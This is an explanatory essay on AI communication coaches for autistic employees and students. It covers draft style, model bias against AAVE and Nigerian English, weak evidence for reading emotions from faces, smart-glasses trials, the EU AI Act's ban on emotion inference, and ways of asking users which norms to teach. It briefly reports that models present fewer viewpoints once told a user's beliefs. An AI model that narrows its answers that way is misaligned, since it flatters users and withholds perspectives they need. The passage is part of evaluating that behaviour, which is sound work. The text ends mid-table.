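Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when their style differs from the writer's, but much of this effect follows almost automatically from how little people edited. On average, 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Those emails will sound like the draft, and a draft that already sounds like the writer can't change her style much. The researchers had also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast in style, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary email tool would change anyone's writing. The more useful finding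 is that people kept most of the draft even when its style was foreign to them, so whoever sets the default style decides a good deal of what colleagues will read.

A developer who switches to a cheaper model may unintentionally change the manners of every user. When the researchers scored 54 candidate drafts, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.3 signs of indirectness and deference per 100 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.3. Prompts in Japanese produced more of these signs than prompts in English, whichever model wrote the draft.

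Setting the style by nationality would be a poor solution. When asked which draft had felt more natural or appropriate, 49 percent of the Japanese participants chose the indirect one, but 19 percent chose the direct one. Among the Americans, 30 percent chose the direct draft, 22 percent chose the indirect one and 40 percent found both equally natural. A coach would do better to show the user two short samples and ask which she would send.

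### Dialect and "professional tone"

Customs also differ between groups in the same country, and models don't treat those groups equally. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China rate texts in AAVE and in standard American English. Every model rated the AAVE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 models. The average gap was 0.77 for professional tone and 0.31 for hireability.

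Dialect bias is a serious problem for workplace coaches, because a developer would likely include "professional tone" in a scoring rubric. Rewriting tools offer it as a setting. A Black employee could write a clear, friendly and accurate message and still lose points, without being able to tell that her dialect was the reason.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used a matched-guise test, which presents the same content in different dialects so that only the dialect can explain a difference in judgment. The models associated AAVE with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", and a Nigerian variety of English with "corrupt", "foreign" and "dangerous". So a developer who fixes the bias against one dialect can't assume she has fixed the bias against the other.

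Writing in standard English can be a requirement, as in safety instructions that every reader must understand. More often it is a custom, and sometimes it is only a prejudice. A coach should check whether the intended reader will understand the message. It should not score "professional tone" unless the developer can say what that score measures apart from dialect. If an employee wants to switch to standard English in an email to a manager she doesn't trust, the coach can help her, much as it could help an autistic user who chooses to mask for one meeting.

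### Declining a manager's request

In a scenario that Sakai and colleagues used in their experiment, a manager asks an employee to lead a client proposal due at the end of next week. The employee already has two projects with critical deadlines in the next ten days, and the proposal would take about 15 more hours.

In the direct draft, GPT-5.5 explained the conflict and wrote, "I can't accept the proposal assignment at this time". It offered to outline the proposal, mentor a colleague who would lead it, or start a first draft. In the indirect draft, Claude gave the same reason and wrote, "I sincerely apologize, but I find it difficult to take this on". It then asked whether the manager would consider someone else.

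Imagine two offices, which could be in two countries or on two floors of the same building. In the direct office, people say no outright. In the indirect office, people apologise when they turn down a manager and avoid a flat "can't". A coach could check the drafts like this:

| What the coach checks | Label | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager learns which work would suffer | Requirement in both offices | Yes | Yes |
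| The manager can tell that he needs someone else | Requirement in both offices | Yes | Yes |
| The refusal is outright | Custom in the direct office | Yes | No |
| The refusal comes with an apology | Custom in the indirect office | No | Yes |

In the direct office, the direct draft scores three out of three and the indirect draft scores two. The scores are reversed in the indirect office. If a developer put all four checks into one rubric, both drafts would score three out of four, and the user wouldn't learn which draft suited her office.

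The labels also make the feedback gentler and more useful. In the indirect office, the coach could tell the person who wrote the direct draft, "Your message works. People here usually apologise as well. Do you want to add that?" She could write "I'm sorry, but I can't take this one on", which is a few words longer but still clear. She could also leave the message alone.

The second requirement is hard to check because it depends on the reader. Sakai and colleagues give "I have a capacity concern this week" as an understated way of saying "I cannot take this on". A manager in the indirect office would probably hear a refusal, but a manager in the direct office might sympathise and still expect the proposal. The coach then has a strong reason to correct the sentence, because the employee would still have work she thinks she has turned down. A manager in the indirect office would understand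 a blunt refusal but might resent it.

If this manager prefers a phone call for bad news, the coach should label that as his personal preference. If the employee is new and doesn't know which kind of office she has joined, the coach can show her both versions, explain the risk of each, and suggest that she ask a colleague how he last turned down a request.

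## Teaching people to read emotions

An employee who has just turned down her manager's request may want to know how he took it. Some AI coaches offer to infer this from his face, his voice or the wording of his reply. Somebody had to decide what anger looks like before the software could detect it, so the result depends on that person's judgment even though it appears to be a measurement.

### How a coach arrives at "angry"

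A camera-based coach records a face and passes the image to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It has learned from many images that people had labelled, and it picks the label that best fits the new image. The coach either shows the user that label or, in practice mode, hides it, asks her to guess, and marks her guess correct if it matches. A text-based coach works in much the same way, but uses a language model to estimate a message's tone from its words.

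Superpower Glass, the Stanford device, pairs Google's smart glasses with a phone app. *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder* (Kuca, Stencel and colleagues, 2026) describes its three activities. In the first, the child tries to provoke an emotion in a relative. In the second, a relative acts out an emotion, and in the third, the family talks while the glasses give cues.

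Choosing which emotion labels the coach can use is already a judgment. If the list has no label for concentration, the coach will label a manager who frowns while adding up figures as angry or sad. The people who label the training images add their own judgments. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces, found moderate to strong agreement in industrialised countries when people chose an emotion word from a short list, but only weak to moderate agreement when they used their own words. So a developer who gives annotators only six labels to choose from will get more consistent data, partly because the choice is limited.

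Posed faces cause a different problem. When researchers ask people to show how they look when angry, the poses match the textbook expression better than people's faces do during real emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues suggest that posing may reveal people's beliefs about expressions rather than their behaviour. A classifier trained on such images learns something closer to a social norm about how anger should look than to how angry people actually look.

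Some tools also apply the norm to the user's own face. Kuca and colleagues describe EmoLand, a web-based game in which autistic children match facial expressions, imitate them, and then earn stars for producing them. A child who is happy but smiles in his own way could fail. Learning what other people's smiles may mean has a purpose besides looking typical, but rewarding a standard smile doesn't seem to have one.

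### The dispute over faces

The view that each emotion has a recognisable facial expression has a long history in psychology and is widespread outside it. Barrett and colleagues tested it for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. An expression would be a good sign of anger if angry people usually made it (reliability) and people who weren't angry seldom did (specificity).

The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion is weak. The largest analysis the reviewers cite covers 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with rates for individual emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. For most emotions that is above chance, but it is far below the 70 percent that the reviewers count as strong evidence. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55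 smiled with crinkled eyes, the supposed sign of real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

Specificity matters just as much to a coach. Suppose a manager is angry in 20 of 100 meetings and scowls in 7 of those 20, the 35 percent rate. He also scowls in 8 of the other 80 meetings because he is concentrating. A coach that spotted every scowl and labelled it "angry" would be wrong 8 times out of 15 and would miss 13 of the 20 angry meetings. The 8 is invented because most studies don't report how often people make a face without having the feeling.

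The same facial expression can also mean different things in different cultures. Studies in the same review found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand read the wide-eyed, gasping face labeled fear in Western textbooks as threat or anger.

Defenders of basic emotion theory, which is behind the textbook faces, think each emotion has a typical expression that people vary, suppress or adapt to local custom, so they don't claim that everyone who is angry scowls. Two of them, Keltner and Cordaro, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions. In a commentary on the review, Tracy and her co-authors argued that expressions are still meaningful, and that researchers should also measure the voice, the body and head movements. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined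 in New Report* summarises their reply.

They have a point, and Barrett and colleagues agree that faces carry information. But the theory doesn't justify having a workplace coach teach people to read faces. If people hide or soften their natural expressions to suit those around them, an office is one of the worst places to read them, and a manager who looks pleasant after a refusal may only be being polite.

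Barrett's group later turned to photographs of professional actors, because ordinary volunteers given a one-line prompt tend to produce stereotyped expressions. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, Barrett says that the same facial movements can express anger, happiness or something else, depending on the context. Actors are still performing, so this work can't show how often people make each expression when they aren't acting.

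### Reading autistic people's expressions

The figures on how often people make the expected facial expression come from studies of what Barrett and colleagues call healthy adults, so they may not hold for autistic people. Crompton and colleagues noted some evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic faces. If the double empathy thesis is right and the misreading goes both ways, a coach that trains only autistic people to read others addresses at most half of it.

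Classifiers may read emotions no better than people do. Sohn and colleagues list a system by Kurian and colleagues that combines facial and vocal expressions to recognise autistic children's emotions. It used videos of 75 children showing behaviours such as head-banging, stimming and spinning. A high accuracy score for such a system means that it agrees with the people who labelled the videos. If they mistook a child's happy stimming for distress, the classifier would learn the same mistake and still score well. Developers should therefore ask the person filmed what he felt, or ask someone who knows him well if he can't say.

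Autistic users may also need less help reading standardised faces than developers assume. *Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping* cites an analysis in which 16 autistic and 17 other children identified emotions in such faces on a screen while wearing an early version of the Stanford glasses. The two groups differed only slightly in accuracy but noticeably in their patterns of answers. With so few children, the study can't rule out a larger difference. A coach should still check what a user can already do before it offers her training.

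### The smart-glasses trial

In the first home study of Superpower Glass, the children's average score on 40 questions about emotions rose from 28.45 to 38, according to Science News' *Google Glass could help children with autism socialize with others*. *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, the researchers' own report, says that 12 of the 14 families noticed more eye contact. The study had no comparison group, so practice with the test or the parents' hopes could explain some of the improvement. The researchers counted the extra eye contact as a success, but it isn't clear that the children benefited from it.

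The Stanford team then ran a randomised trial with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, of whom 63 were boys. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis. The researchers asked 40 families to also use the glasses at home for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks, while the other 31 carried on as before.

The children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, a questionnaire about everyday skills. The researchers described this as comparable to the gain from standard therapy. The glasses group also did better on the three other main measures, but not by enough to pass the trial's threshold for significance. Two of those three tested emotion recognition directly, including the Emotion Guessing Game, on which the children in the uncontrolled pilot had improved.

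So the trial found a benefit in daily behaviour, but no firm evidence that the children had learned to read faces, the skill that was supposed to produce that benefit. As in the waiting-list trials of PEERS, the ratings came from caregivers who had helped with the sessions, in this case through the Vineland, and the comparison group got no extra attention. A fairer comparison would give the other families the same guessing games without the glasses.

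Kuca and colleagues report that families completed about 12 of the 24 planned sessions on average, and that eight withdrew. The home setting also limits the result. Rapaport notes in a 2019 news report that the children wore the glasses only at home with relatives or close friends. Dawson, who commented on the trial, said it was still unclear whether the device would be feasible in real-world settings. Rapaport also reports that Wall, one of the researchers, founded a company that was working with Stanford on digital devices for autism.

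### Robots, games and newer tools

Other aids have produced clearer gains on tests of emotion, usually with very few children. In one randomised trial in Kuca and colleagues' review, a small humanoid robot called NAO helped a therapist deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, and the seven children in the robot group raised their scores on a test of emotion comprehension by 59 percent. EmoLand was tested with 12 children aged 4 to 7. Their average score for recognising expressions on static cards rose from 2.19 to 3.07, and they earned stars for their own expressions four times as often as before. That study had no control group, and recognising a drawn or photographed face is close to what the game teaches. A virtual-reality programme improved children's scores for expressing emotion, but their scores on tests of reading faces and eyes did not improve significantly.

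The strongest of the robot studies may be a Greek one with 51 children, reviewed in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* (Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues, 2025). Children improved with or without a robot, but those who had one gained more in emotion recognition. The pandemic prevented a follow-up, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted.

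The newest tools combine several signals, as Tracy and her co-authors recommended for research. They may pick up a sarcastic tone that a still image would not capture, but someone has to label the added voice or body data and decide, for example, what a flat voice means. Sohn and colleagues found that most generative AI systems for autism, including those that recognise emotions, were still prototypes or early experiments. One project in Tsapanou and colleagues' review used brain-activity sensors to judge whether five children were paying attention, and it was right 72.5 percent of the time.

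A buyer most needs evidence about daily life, and there is little of it. Barrett and colleagues, citing two earlier reviews, write that training autistic people on standard faces doesn't carry over well to real-world skills. Seven years later, Kuca and colleagues found very little data on whether skills learned with AI tools last for months in ordinary settings. They still call the tools "highly promising", which seems generous. None of their 14 studies included an adult, so a company that sells emotion-reading glasses to autistic employees can't cite them as evidence that its product works.

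### The EU ban at work and in education

European lawmakers banned some of these tools partly because the science is weak. The EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had identified: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The lawmakers were also concerned about the power employers and schools hold, since an employee or pupil can't easily refuse.

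In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, posture or typing rhythm. Software may detect a smile but may not infer from it that the person is happy. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system could in principle label a colleague "tired" but not "sad".

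The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements, and excludes monitoring employees for stress or burnout. But it gives assistance for autistic employees or students as an example of a permitted medical use, and mentions in a footnote helping them understand their colleagues' emotions.

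These guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement.

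Emotion recognition not covered by the ban is still "high-risk" under the Act and will be subject to stricter duties from 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidance puts smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate in that category, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

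### Glasses, tone checkers and a school app

An autistic employee might wear glasses that label her colleagues' emotions. The glasses infer emotions from faces in a workplace, so they need the medical exception. The autism example in the Commission's footnote describes almost exactly this use, but ordinary consumer glasses have no CE mark as a medical device. Whether the example applies without that mark is unsettled, and an employer would be unwise to assume it does. If the employer supplies the glasses, the Commission also expects an explicit need, safeguards, and no other use of the data.

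If she buys the glasses herself, it's less clear who is responsible. The Act puts duties on "deployers", which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* defines as organisations, or individuals acting in a professional capacity, that use an AI system. An employee who wears her own glasses to a meeting may or may not qualify. The European Commission explains that since August 2026, deployers have also had to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. A notice to her colleagues could reveal that she is autistic, unless the employer words it to avoid identifying her.

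The ban doesn't cover glasses that read only customers' emotions, and the Commission gives the example of a call centre that detects angry callers to help its staff cope. But a shop assistant's glasses would also see colleagues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Commission deals only superficially with systems that could read both customers and staff.

A tool that judges the tone of a written message is outside the ban, because wording isn't biometric data. Most questions an autistic employee would ask a chatbot about an email are therefore outside it too. The ban can apply if the tool also analyses her typing rhythm, or listens to a call and comments on the speaker's voice. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers software whose main job is something else, such as a meeting transcriber that also infers emotions. An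 employer who uses a text tool to assess staff may face the high-risk rules for employment instead.

Whether the ban covers a school's practice app depends on whether the app uses the camera to infer pupils' emotions. An app that asks pupils to match stored pictures to emotion words does not, so the ban shouldn't affect it. The Commission says a language app that infers emotions is lawful when someone uses it outside an educational institution, but prohibited when the institution requires it. A school that only recommends such an app falls between those two cases.

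A school might be able to use such an app lawfully in two ways. It could rely on the medical exception for autistic pupils, though the same doubt about CE marks applies. Or it could rely on the Commission's allowance for role-play, as in training actors or teachers, provided the results can't affect anyone's evaluation or certification. It is unsettled whether social-skills practice for children counts as such role-play. A similar allowance lets employees use emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources or affect their careers.

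Scoring a child's imitation of a smile is another borderline case. "Raise the corners of your mouth" describes a movement, which software may detect, while "You don't look happy yet" is probably an inference about emotion. Feedback on the movement might be legal, but it would still teach the child to perform a standard face.

The Act's ban mentions only emotions, but the Commission thinks it also covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that EU data-protection law defines biometric data more narrowly than the Act does, as data that can identify a specific person. If a court applied that definition, many emotion-reading tools would fall outside the ban.

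### "He is angry" or "you could ask him"

*Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of a woman's face in which viewers read a different emotion once they see the rest of the picture. She is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister in the 2008 US Open. An AI coach given only her face could confidently misidentify her emotion.

The coach could instead report what it detected, offer several readings and suggest a way to find out. After the refused request, it might tell the employee, "He frowned and gave a short answer. He may be annoyed, or he may be working out who else could do it. You could ask, 'Does that leave you with a problem?'" The employee knows things the camera can't detect, such as whether the other man always frowns when he plans. In practice mode, the coach could give credit for a plausible second reading or a good question, instead of for matching the label.

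This form has drawbacks. Three readings are too many to take in on a pair of glasses while someone is talking, so the form works better in a review after the meeting. Some users also find open questions stressful and want one best guess. A coach can give them one, with a reason and a plain statement that it may be wrong. But a figure such as "87 percent angry" would be misleading if it measured only how closely the face resembled posed angry faces. The softer wording also doesn't avoid the EU ban, since a camera-based coach that lists annoyance as a possibility is probably still inferring an emotion.

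Asking people how they feel isn't always wise either. A manager who has already said he is furious won't welcome the question. If a stranger is shouting at the user on a train, the coach should suggest that she move away, whether the stranger is angry or frightened.

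## Asking people which norms they want taught, and acting on the answers

A developer can ask users whether they would rather have three interpretations of a manager's frown or one best guess, and what they want the coach to teach. But their answers will depend on how she asks, and some will conflict.

### How to ask

The developer starts with a list of target behaviours. Each should be narrow enough that everyone who accepts it is accepting the same thing. "Asking about a colleague's weekend before raising a work problem" is narrow enough, but "improving conversation" could mean small talk, changing the subject or asking more questions. The list should also give a situation and a purpose for each behaviour, since someone might want to practise small talk for a client dinner but not need it at her desk.

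The developer then decides whom to ask and what each group's answers can settle. Users have authority over their own goals. Autistic advisers can recognise a lesson that would strain or demean someone, and they need the power to stop it, because otherwise the developer can ignore their objections. Conversation partners can say how a remark comes across to them, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what the user does about it. Employers can say what a job requires. If the developer pooled all these answers, fifty managers could outvote ten users on the users' own facial expressions.

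People give more useful answers about concrete replies than about abstract values. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers gathered the public's preferences on an online discussion platform, turned them into a "constitution" of general principles, and trained a model to follow it. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries instead ranked four possible chatbot replies to each prompt, without having to read the company's rulebook for its models. Ranking suits a coach better because almost everyone agrees that a message to a colleague should be respectful, but people disagree about whether "That won't work" is respectful.

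The developer should record people's reasons along with their choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which participants ranked replies to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. Suppose two users of a coach reject a model answer that opens with praise, one because the praise seems insincere and the other because the message is too long. A shorter compliment would satisfy only the second user, but a developer who had recorded only the rejections wouldn't know that.

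Lastly, the developer should keep the disagreement visible. Hitzig and colleagues released their criteria as a full set and a core set. The full set has about 15 criteria per prompt, and some contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The core set keeps at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible. The researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A coach's rubric has to be short, so it will resemble the core set, but the developer should keep the full set too so reviewers can see whose wishes she left out.

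### What 235 autistic adults accepted

Baiden and colleagues ran one of the few surveys that ask autistic people which goals are worth teaching. They recruited 235 autistic adults online to complete the Autism Intervention Attitudes Scale, which has 41 statements about behavioural programmes for autistic children, 19 on goals and 22 on methods. The researchers, two of whom are autistic, wrote the statements by drawing on their experience, published research and criticisms in self-advocates' forums. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the researchers counted any degree of agreement as acceptance.

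They also looked for goals that people tended to rate alike, and found three clusters. These are the results for 18 of the goals:

| Cluster | Share of respondents who accepted each goal |
|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | Reducing danger 96%; improving quality of life 91%; reducing self-injury 91%; increasing independence 88%; toileting 88% |
| Social | Improving communication skills 92%; interpersonal skills 80%; learning the rules of interaction 69%; conversation ability 64%; school readiness 49% |
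| Controversial | Reducing inattention or hyperactivity 49%; improving sensory tolerance 37%; reducing picky eating 32%; reducing noncompliance 27%; increasing eye contact 20%; reducing vocal stimming 19%; reducing motor stimming 12%; reducing fixations 9% |

The clusters reflect patterns in the answers rather than popularity, so school readiness and reducing inattention are in different clusters even though they have the same level of support.

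Sixty-nine percent of respondents accepted learning the rules of interaction as a goal, but only 20 percent accepted increasing eye contact, and more than half strongly rejected it. These answers fit a coach that explains what people expect without drilling users to look typical. Support for the social goals was often lukewarm, though. Learning the rules averaged only 4.0 ("slightly agree"). Baiden and colleagues suggest that such goals are too broad to judge without more detail. "Communication skills" could mean insisting on speech, which 13 percent supported as the main focus, or using any method that works, which 99 percent supported.

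The sample limits what a developer can conclude. People who answer an online survey about autism programmes can read it, have internet access and usually care about the subject. Of the 235 respondents, 82 percent were white and only 43 were men. The average age at diagnosis was about 25, and only 30 percent knew that they had received a behavioural programme as children. Baiden and colleagues note that having been in such a programme wasn't significantly related to people's answers, but their analysis found the evidence on this point inconclusive. Non-binary people, who made up about a fifth of the sample, were less likely than men to accept the uncontroversial and social goals, so the mix of respondents did affect the results.

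The wording may also have affected the answers. The researchers hadn't tested how people understood the statements, and they think "support" might have provoked less opposition than "intervention". The statements gave no context, and the paper doesn't report the comments in which people could explain their answers. Above all, respondents were judging what adults should teach children, and someone who opposes training a four-year-old to make eye contact may still want to practise it herself before an interview.

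### Boards, co-writing and comparing replies

An advisory board can give reasons that a survey leaves out, and can reject the question itself. NeuroBridge's autistic advisers, for example, proposed a clarifying question that a survey about the character's existing lines wouldn't have produced. But three advisers can't represent the range of users, and long-serving members may come to think like the developers. Baiden and colleagues want such advisers to be paid. They add that few programmes have systematically consulted autistic people, so nobody yet knows the best way to do it.

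When users and developers write model answers together, users can add replies that the developer hadn't thought of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that even a diverse group of people can't choose a view that was never among the options. Co-writing is still rare in this field. *How Do Speech-Language Pathology Social Communication Interventions Incorporate the Strengths and Perspectives* (Albin, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of programmes for autistic children and found none that had used co-design, in which the people affected help to create a programme.

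Side-by-side comparison is quicker and works with many more people, but a reply that reads well on a screen can be exhausting to produce every day. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A developer can reduce the problem by asking about each pair both "Which would you rather receive?" and "Which could you imagine saying on a bad day?"

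Comparisons also show that a group's criteria predict one person's preferences poorly. Hitzig and colleagues turned their criteria into scores and tested them on new replies with 982 people. When two replies had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about 75 percent of pairs correctly. So a rubric that suits users on average may still be wrong for a particular user of the coach.

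These methods work best together. A board can correct the list of behaviours, a few users can help write replies, and a larger group can compare the replies. A survey can then measure how common each preference is.

### When a parent and a child disagree

Children usually can't give legal consent to a service, but they can say yes or no, which ASAN calls assent. ASAN wants practitioners to ask autistic people about their goals and, if someone has no way to communicate yet, to make their best guess from the person's needs and strengths. When others have to set a goal, they should explain why, say what it will help with, and leave the person as much control as possible.

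Researchers seldom ask children what they want taught. None of the studies in Albin and colleagues' review reported children's views on the goals or on how to measure success. Seventeen reported parents' views on the goals, though parents often only chose from options set by professionals. Two studies let children influence the activities, by choosing a partner or a topic of conversation. Most of the studies included children of five or younger, who are harder to ask, but researchers can use drawings, photographs, gestures and visual aids to get their views. An AI coach could show a child two cartoon replies and a button for "neither".

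Sixty-two percent of the adults in Baiden and colleagues' survey agreed that parents should play a leading role in setting goals, and 95 percent said the same of autistic children who can communicate their needs. Many respondents must have agreed with both, but the survey doesn't show who they think should prevail when parent and child disagree.

A father might want his 11-year-old daughter to practise eye contact before she starts at a new school, and she might refuse. He may know something about the school that she doesn't, such as how the pupils treated her cousin, and he is entitled to tell her. But his authority is strongest where her safety is at stake, as with the boy in ASAN's example who runs into the road, and weakest where the goal is to look typical. The coach should therefore accept her refusal for now. It could offer a lesson on what to do if someone teases her, or help her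 father write to her teacher that she listens while looking away.

If she agrees instead, the coach should still ask her when her father isn't beside her, and let her stop later. When a goal is added through the parent's settings page, the coach should show her who added it and why. Albin and colleagues mention an Australian guideline that asks practitioners to consider how social-communication goals affect a child's identity and to document how they protect it. A school that assigns a coach could keep a similar record.

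### Three ways to handle disagreement

Even adults with equal authority will disagree about what a coach should say. AI researchers study this problem as pluralistic alignment, which means designing a model to serve people whose values differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three approaches. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, let the user steer it towards one perspective, or give each answer as often as a given population would.

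Sorensen and colleagues call presenting the range of reasonable answers Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if many people would agree with it. A coach using this approach would show more than one acceptable reply. For turning down a colleague's lunch invitation, it might suggest "No thanks", "No thanks, I need a quiet hour", or "Not today, but how about Thursday?", with a note that the last one commits the user to Thursday. The developer still has to decide which replies fall outside the range. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, and a coach shouldn't list an insult as one style among several.

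By default, models don't represent the range of people's views well. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 1,208 Americans write down their views on contested questions, rate how well eight models' answers represented those views, and vote on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Across 60 questions, the models covered an average of 39 percent of the views. Even the best answers from all eight together covered only 69 percent. Newer models have replaced these eight, but the method would work for a coach, with autistic and non-autistic users rating whether its suggestions included something they would say.

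A coach may also narrow the range of views it presents to please the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models present fewer viewpoints when given the user's beliefs. If a user says that small talk is pointless, the coach might stop mentioning that some of her colleagues enjoy it. A reviewer can check for this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Training may help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier method combined several models.

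A coach can let the user choose a setting, such as "direct" or "formal", and then follow it. This suits a coach because the user bears the consequences of its advice. The danger is stereotyping, which Sorensen and colleagues associate with broad categories. The designer of an "autistic" setting would have to assume what autistic people like, which isn't necessary for settings that describe the messages themselves, such as "literal wording" or "short messages".

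A setting can change the advice a great deal and still make it worse. Wu and Bodhwani propose a check that compares the model with real people before and after steering:

*improvement = distance(default advice, people's preferences) − distance(steered advice, people's preferences)*

Suppose 60 percent of the staff in an office prefer an outright refusal to a hinted one. By default, the coach recommends outright refusals 30 percent of the time, 30 points below the staff's preference. With the setting "direct office", it recommends them every time, 40 points above, so the improvement is −10 points. The user would notice that the advice had changed, but wouldn't know that it had overshot. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, where a good setting should change little.

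An employer who steers a coach towards company policy needs to check more than its final answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one of the areas it tested, models with about equally accurate output differed greatly in how faithfully they applied an organisation's values. A coach could pass an employer's test cases and then, in a new situation, give advice that the policy was never meant to support.

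A model **matches a population** when it gives each answer about as often as people in that population would. Wu and Bodhwani write this as *P*(model gives answer *y* to question *x*) ≈ *P*(people give answer *y* to question *x*). This would be a strange way to give advice, because if 70 percent of colleagues liked a greeting before a request, the coach would recommend one to only about seven users in ten. Matching makes more sense for simulated partners. If three in ten real colleagues mind a blunt message, about three in ten simulated ones should too, so that the user doesn't learn to expect offence always or never.

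The developer then has to decide which population to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises this problem and adds that opinions often reflect existing inequalities, so matching them faithfully can reproduce prejudice. A simulated office that matched a real one might include people who look down on stimming. Some users may want to practice dealing with such people, but this should be optional.

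A model can also match the average preference and still make serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, which could be autistic and non-autistic colleagues. In one group, 80 percent prefer option A, and in the other, 20 percent do. A model that reversed the two figures would still match the overall average of 50 percent, but it would be off by 60 percentage points for each group. A model can even come close to the overall figures without ever giving an answer that one person in ten prefers.

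Researchers have done less practical work on this approach. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure the mismatch between a model's answers and a distribution of human values, but few try to correct it. Wu and Bodhwani's review of 70 works, up to October 2026, found no eligible study that tested whether models cover the range of views *within* a subgroup. So a developer can't assume that a model that covers the public's disagreements will also cover those among autistic people.

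For most coaching, it is best to let users choose which norms they are taught and to show them a small range of norms when they haven't chosen. The coach should match a population's norms in the role-play instead.

### Forty users and eye contact

In an invented example, a developer asks 40 users whether the coach should give them feedback on eye contact. Eighteen answer "never", 14 answer "only if I ask" and 8 answer "yes". She combines these answers without thinking about what they will control.

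The same wishes can lead to opposite results, depending on how the developer words the ballot. If the most popular answer wins, the coach never mentions eye contact, which suits 18 people but takes the lesson away from the 22 who wanted it at least sometimes. If the developer had asked only whether the coach should offer such feedback, the 14 would probably have said yes, and the vote would have been 22 to 18 in favour. She might then switch it on for everyone, and 32 people would get feedback they hadn't asked for.

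Averaging is no better. If "never" counts as 0, "only if I ask" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the total is 30 and the mean is 0.75, or 37.5 percent of the maximum. A developer might then give eye contact 37.5 percent of its full weight in the rubric, which nobody chose. The 18 people who said "never" would still lose points for looking away, the 14 who said "only if I ask" would lose them without having asked, and the 8 who said "yes" would get weaker feedback than they wanted. The scoring also wrongly treats "only if I ask" as half of a "yes", when it is a condition.

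With an opt-in setting, the feedback stays off until a user requests it for one session or turns it on permanently. The 18 never see it, the 14 request it when they want it, and the 8 turn it on once. This gives all 40 what they asked for without requiring the developer to decide who is right about eye contact.

Opt-in has small drawbacks here. The 8 have to know that the setting exists, so the coach should mention it once during set-up, in the same tone as the other options. The reasons behind the answers also matter. Some of the 18 may have meant "I don't want this", and opt-in is enough for them. Others may have meant "nobody should teach this, because employers will start to require it". Leaving the feature off on their own phones doesn't address that worry, though preventing employers from switching it on would help.

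The method works because one user's choice barely affects another's. It wouldn't work for a rule against threatening colleagues, because other people bear the consequences if a user opts out.

### One page per behaviour

The developer can put the results into a one-page record for each behaviour. For eye contact, it might look like this, with the details again invented:

| Entry | Eye contact in work conversations |
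|---|---|
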